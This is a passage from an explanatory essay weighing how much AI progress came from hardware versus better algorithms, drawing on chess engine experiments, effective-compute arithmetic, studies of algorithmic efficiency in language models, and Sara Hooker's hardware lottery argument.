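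Astra's best run still cost about $340 for each of the 55 hidden games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game, plus $5 if they completed it. According to TBPN Digest, ARC Prize had capped each official run at $10,000 so that companies couldn't overwhelm the test with computation, but all the Astra runs it published cost more.

Improving a model's guesses can save far more money than waiting for cheaper chips. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of proving a theorem and each attempt costs $300, a proof will cost about $300 million on average. A model with a 1% chance would bring that down to $30,000. If chips delivered 30% more computation per dollar each year, the first model's cost per proof would take about 35 years to fall that far.

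## How much of AI's progress came from hardware

The most direct way to separate the effects of hardware and ideas over a field's history is to run old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones. If an old program plays or predicts better on a new computer, the improvement comes from the hardware. If a new program does better than the old one on the old computer, the improvement comes from the ideas in it. If the hardware-alone thesis is right, running old programs on new computers should recover most of the progress, and running new programs on old computers should recover very little.

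Researchers combine both kinds of improvement in a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency.

Physical compute is the number of operations a machine actually performs. Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how many times more computation an older reference method would need to reach the same performance. Suppose a laboratory trains one model with 10²³ FLOP. Four years later it trains another with 10²⁵ FLOP, using a method that needs a tenth as much computation for the same result. Physical compute has grown 100-fold and efficiency tenfold, so effective compute, the product of the two, has grown 1,000-fold. The new model should do as well as one trained by the old method with 10²⁶ FLOP.

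Because the two factors multiply, people usually compare them on a logarithmic scale. In this example, extra computation accounts for two of the three factors of ten, or two-thirds of the progress. Ordinary percentages would be confusing because they add up to more than 100%. The laboratory would have lost 90% of its effective compute without the new method and 99% without the extra computation.

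### Swapping programs and computers in chess

Chess is a good place to start because old programs still run and the rating lists go back decades. Each year's best program ran on that year's computers, so the lists alone can't separate hardware gains from software gains. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the top program in 1984 was rated 1,631 Elo on a 4 MHz processor. In 2005 Shredder 9, running at 1,200 MHz, overtook the best human players.

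Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. Her evidence was noisy but consistent with hardware having produced about half of the gain. Some of the evidence came from experiments in the 1970s by Ken Thompson, who made versions of his program Belle play each other to isolate the effect of speed. Each extra level of search added about 200 points up to a rating of 2,000, and less after that. A program needed about six times the speed to search one level deeper, so doubling the speed added somewhat under 80 points.

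Hardware and software gains are easy to confuse when both change at once, as they did on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list in 2008. The association moved its tests to computers with four times as many processor cores, each twice as fast, and to a 64-bit operating system. The average program on its list gained 120 points. At the same time, a new version of the program Rybka took the lead, and it also made a large jump on lists whose hardware had not changed. Someone who saw only the Swedish list could have credited the jump to either cause. On equal hardware, Rybka 4.1 rated about 200 points higher than the version that had led in 2006, so that gain came from software.

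*Measuring hardware overhang*, by hippke, reports that a recent version of the chess program Stockfish reaches Deep Blue's level on a 486 personal computer from 1994. Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to play that well in 1997. By hippke's estimate, modern chess algorithms need about a hundredth of the computation, a saving equivalent to ten years of hardware progress.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. A good processor for under $1,000 became about eight times faster in those years, but Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13, so the new hardware could not close the gap. Hardware and software together increased effective compute by 8 × 32, or 256-fold. That is eight doublings, three of which came from hardware.

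The shares in rating points are similar but depend on the rating scale. Running Stockfish 3 eight times faster raised its rating by 189 points. That is half of the 379-point gap between the versions on a list that compares many programs, but only 30% of the 631-point gap measured by testing Stockfish against itself. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* concludes that self-testing inflates the difference.

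In chess, running old methods on new machines recovers between a third and a half of the progress. Hardware was therefore clearly important, but its contribution falls well short of what the hardware-alone thesis requires.

However, some of the modern program's strength may still come from newer hardware. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes matches between old and new programs at several levels of computing power. If the newer program were worth a 32-fold speed-up on a current machine but only a fourfold one on a machine from the 1990s, much of the software gain would be adaptation to faster computers. The article also notes that programmers used large computers to produce some of the knowledge in modern programs, such as tables of solved endings, so a programmer in 1994 could have run that software but could not have produced all of it. hippke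 found that neural-network chess programs lose more strength on slow machines than conventional ones do, which is some evidence of adaptation.

Results in other fields are close to those in chess. In 2020 Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider tested programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true, a search problem with a combinatorial explosion. Programs from 2019 running on computers from about 1999 solved roughly as many problems as programs from the early 2000s running on 2019 computers. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 neural network that read handwritten digits and used modern training methods to cut its errors by 60% while keeping it the same size.

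### Three estimates for language models

Repeating the full experiment with language models would require training an old design with a current budget, which would probably cost millions of dollars and produce a model with little practical use. Researchers have therefore mostly compared existing models and used statistics to separate the causes.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected the results of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text. They took the usual scaling law and replaced the number of parameters N with an effective number that grows every year even if N stays the same:

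N_eff = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀)).

Y is the year a model came out, Y₀ is a reference year, and g is a growth rate estimated from the data. The amount of training text is treated the same way. The computation needed to reach a fixed error halved about every eight months, so it fell nearly threefold per year. The 95% interval for the halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to a yearly fall of between about sixfold and less than twofold.

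By extrapolation, better methods between 2014 and 2023 had the same effect as increasing computation about 22,000-fold, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. Together they multiplied effective compute by about 22 billion. Physical compute accounted for 58% of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

Much of the millionfold increase came from spending, as it did between GPT-4 and Grok 4. If chips improved by 30% a year, they would have provided only a tenfold gain in nine years, and larger budgets and longer runs would have provided the remaining factor of 100,000. On these figures, better methods contributed far more than the falling prices that Moravec relied on.

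The factor of 22,000 is uncertain. Ho and colleagues never observed a gain that large between any two models, and they say their results are not good evidence that a tiny model with every modern improvement could match a much larger one. Their method also counts better training text as algorithmic progress. Parker Whitfill wrote in 2025 that developers with more computation may also have better methods, and that correcting for this might reduce the estimated gain by about a factor of ten.

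Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced prediction error with test scores. Most tests become too easy within a few years, so they put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. Each model has a capability c and each test a difficulty d, and the predicted score depends on c − d, reaching 50% when the two are equal. They then assumed that

c = k ln F + b,

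where F is training compute, k is the benefit of more computation, and b is the quality of the method. To estimate k, they used families of Meta's Llama models, because the members of a family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed capability fell by

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

times per year. But the answer depends heavily on k. Llama 2 gives fourfold and Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

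*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate for models from 2023 to 2025. It draws a line through the models that used the least training compute for their ability at each date. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published both this paper and Grace's report.

| Study | What it compares | Yearly fall in computation needed |
|---|---|---|
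| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Error in predicting text | about 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Test scores of leading models | about 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| MIRI, 2025 | Cheapest models to catch up | 16- to 60-fold |

These figures measure different things. The 2024 estimate covers only learning from text, while MIRI's also includes everything done to a model afterwards, such as training it to reason. A developer who is catching up can also use distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of a model called BERT and took 3% as much computation to train, not counting the computation used to train BERT itself. Developers of newer models have also had longer to tune them to popular tests.

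Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews estimates of progress from better methods and data, which range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold per year. Its author, who worked on the 2024 estimate, now guesses about tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. A comparison of two OpenAI models avoids most of the statistics. The 2025 model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but scores much higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The improvement must therefore have come from methods and data, and it suggests two- to fivefold progress per year.

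The author also doubts that anyone has invented enough new algorithms to explain a tenfold gain in efficiency each year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet their designs are fairly similar. Better data may explain much of the difference. Developers now filter their text heavily, have models write some of it, and pay billions of dollars for training material. These estimates label the resulting gains "algorithmic", though most of this work involves neither hardware nor algorithms.

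### Gains that grow with the computer

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained small transformers, changed one component at a time and measured how much more computation each change required. Most individual improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two.

They also compared a modern transformer with the LSTM, the network most language researchers used before 2017. An LSTM reads one token at a time and keeps a running memory of what it has read. On a small computing budget, all the changes together reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate savings would have predicted 21.7. Adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested, including better data, brought the total to about 76, which left a 290-fold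 gap.

Most of the missing gain appeared when they trained larger networks. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM kept growing with the amount of computation. A little algebra explains how this can happen. Suppose the old method's reducible error falls as a/C^p and the new method's as b/C^q, with q larger than p. Setting the errors equal shows that the new method saves a factor of

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/q) × C^(1 − p/q).

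If p and q are equal, the saving is the same at every scale. If p is three-quarters of q, the saving grows tenfold whenever the computation grows 10,000-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model of 2023. They estimated these savings:

| Change | Saving |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352-fold |
| Better division of computation between parameters and text | 3.7-fold |
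| All the other changes | 2.6-fold |

The product is about 3,360. On a log scale, the first two changes account for 88% of it, and both save more compute as budgets grow. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the improvements together might cut the compute needed only about 20-fold. That is less than the 32-fold gain from a decade of Moore's law, so a researcher with a small computer gained less from better methods than from better chips.

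Credit cannot be divided cleanly between hardware and algorithms because the compute saved by better algorithms depends on scale. The saving was twentyfold at a small scale and 3,360-fold at a large one, and the additional factor of about 170 required both the transformer and the larger compute budget. Multiplying physical compute by a fixed efficiency assigns that factor to algorithms, but assigning it to hardware would be just as reasonable.

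The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline used for comparison. A developer with no new ideas could train the same kind of modern transformer every year on a growing budget, using a mixture of experts, which runs only part of the network on each token. Its efficiency would appear to rise by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but would stay at twice that of an ordinary transformer. A graph can therefore show rapid algorithmic progress even if researchers have invented nothing recently.

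These conclusions extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude, from experiments on networks with fewer than 30 million parameters to 2023 budgets. LSTMs might also have done better with more careful tuning, since researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two slopes by 25% in each direction, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

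### Looking for a secret sauce

Large developers keep many of their methods private, and such methods could matter more than the published ones. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for them in the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, and fitted

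ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 log₁₀ C + period + developer + remainder,

where y is the score after allowing for lucky guesses. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. Ten times more computation adds 0.79, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%. The period term captures methods that spread to everyone, the developer term captures a company's lasting advantage, and the remainder belongs to the particular model.

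They then split the improvement between pairs of models into these parts. The first pair below is the top scorers at the beginning and end of the period. The second is an early model that passed a low threshold and the smallest later model to pass it.

| Source of change | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
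| Developer's methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Particular model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Among frontier models, training compute grew about 5,000-fold and accounts for more than all of the improvement in performance. Mertens and colleagues conclude that scale explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. Among less capable models, better methods let a developer reach the same score with a fiftieth of the computation. Some developers are consistently more efficient than others, by up to 61-fold, so they do seem to have effective proprietary methods. But efficiency also varies within a company. After adjusting for date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile uses computation 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, which suggests that companies don't fully control how efficient their models are.

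This is the best recent evidence for the importance of computation, but it has weaknesses. Nearly all the models are transformers, so the data can't show what the same budgets would have achieved without that architecture. The analysis also excludes reasoning models, and when the ten that were available are included, the frontier depends less on scale.

The figure for GPT-4.5's computation, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is also an outside estimate. It is eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, a later model. If the true figure were a tenth as large, the contribution of computation would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, which is still most of the gain. Mertens and colleagues got a similar result when they removed such estimates.

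The fall in computation for small models is less impressive than it looks. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model, already trained on 8 trillion tokens, and retraining what was left. The study's figure for Minitron 4B matches the retraining alone. By C = 6ND, training the larger model took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly six times as much as Flan UL2.

The shared progress is also uneven. It amounts to a 7.5-fold saving between the first and last periods, or about 3.5-fold per year, close to the 2024 estimate. But all of the saving appears between the first and second periods, with no further gain estimated between the second and the third, which covers mid-2024 to early 2025.

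### A better model from a smaller budget

More training compute does not always produce a better model. GPT-5 is better than GPT-4.5, which was released six months earlier, but Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5. OpenAI has not published either figure. According to Epoch AI, new ways of training models to reason had become a better use of money than more training on text. Applying them at GPT-4.5's scale would have taken more time and more training tasks, so OpenAI applied them to a smaller model.

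GPT-5 was nevertheless clearly better. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built in 2025, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort has a capability of 2.65 and GPT-4.5 has 2.09. With their average value of k, closing that gap by training compute alone would take

e^(0.56/0.168) ≈ 28

times as much. Their lowest and highest values of k give about 106 and 16.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to GPT-4.5, because GPT-5 uses far more computation on each answer, which offsets some of the saving in training. The case shows that training compute is not a reliable way to rank models, but not that computation had stopped mattering. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next generation to use more training compute again, once the new methods were ready to be scaled up.

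### Whether computation buys ideas

Supporters of hardware can also give it some of the credit for new methods, because researchers need computers to find them. Large companies now work much as Moravec recommended in 1976, by trying many schemes and learning from the results. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, most of it on experiments and other research rather than the final training of models it released.

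In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a team from the University of Chicago reports that the largest algorithmic advances of the past needed a lot of computation to develop and validate, so researchers could not just find them in small experiments and then scale them up. This fits the results on scale-dependent gains. If a new design cuts computation by a factor of two in a small test and a hundred in a large one, a laboratory that can run only small tests may discard it.

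Evidence on the other side comes from Peter Barnett, who in 2025 catalogued 36 innovations in language-model training and estimated the computation behind each. He found that researchers could have developed about half of them with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or with only eight current AI chips. But his count gives every innovation equal weight, so the two findings can both be true if the most important ideas are in the half that needed more computation.

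Those who give more credit to ideas can answer that the hardware would have achieved much less without the new methods. By the extrapolation above, matching an early transformer of 2023 size with an LSTM would have taken 352 times as much computation. An increase that large takes 22 years if it comes from chips improving by 30% a year, and more than four years even if training budgets grow fourfold annually. LSTMs do improve with scale, but companies might not have kept multiplying their budgets for such poor returns.

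Both arguments are sound, and together they cast doubt on whether progress can be divided into shares, because the transformer and large computing budgets each made the other much more valuable. The evidence on research computing supports the claim that more power is part of the shortest path. It doesn't show that power is enough without a major new idea, because the experiments produced new ideas.

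### The hardware lottery

Hardware also influences which ideas succeed. Sara Hooker argued in "The Hardware Lottery" (2020) that a research idea can win because it suits the available computers and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had worked out backpropagation and convolutional networks by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to the huge number of simple multiplications these methods need. Graphics chips, developed for video games, can do many of these multiplications at once, but AI researchers adopted them widely only after 2010.

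In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network with a billion connections, which became famous for learning to detect cats. A year later, Adam Coates and colleagues trained a network of that size on three machines with graphics chips.

Hooker's argument also applies to the transformer. During training, a transformer can process all the tokens in a passage at once, which keeps a graphics chip busy. An LSTM has to finish one token before it starts the next, so much of the chip stands idle. Counting FLOP misses this advantage, so the estimates above understate how much the transformer helped people who had graphics chips. It might have helped much less on a different kind of machine.

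Chip makers have since designed their products around the operations that successful networks use, which makes it harder for other ideas to compete. In 2019 Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google reported that capsule networks, a proposed alternative to ordinary image networks, relied on unusual operations that ran slowly on existing chips. Researchers therefore had trouble testing them at a useful size, and nobody knows whether they would have worked well. According to Hooker, a new chip built for such an idea would take two or three years and cost tens of millions of dollars, and few people would spend that on a method that has never had a fair test.
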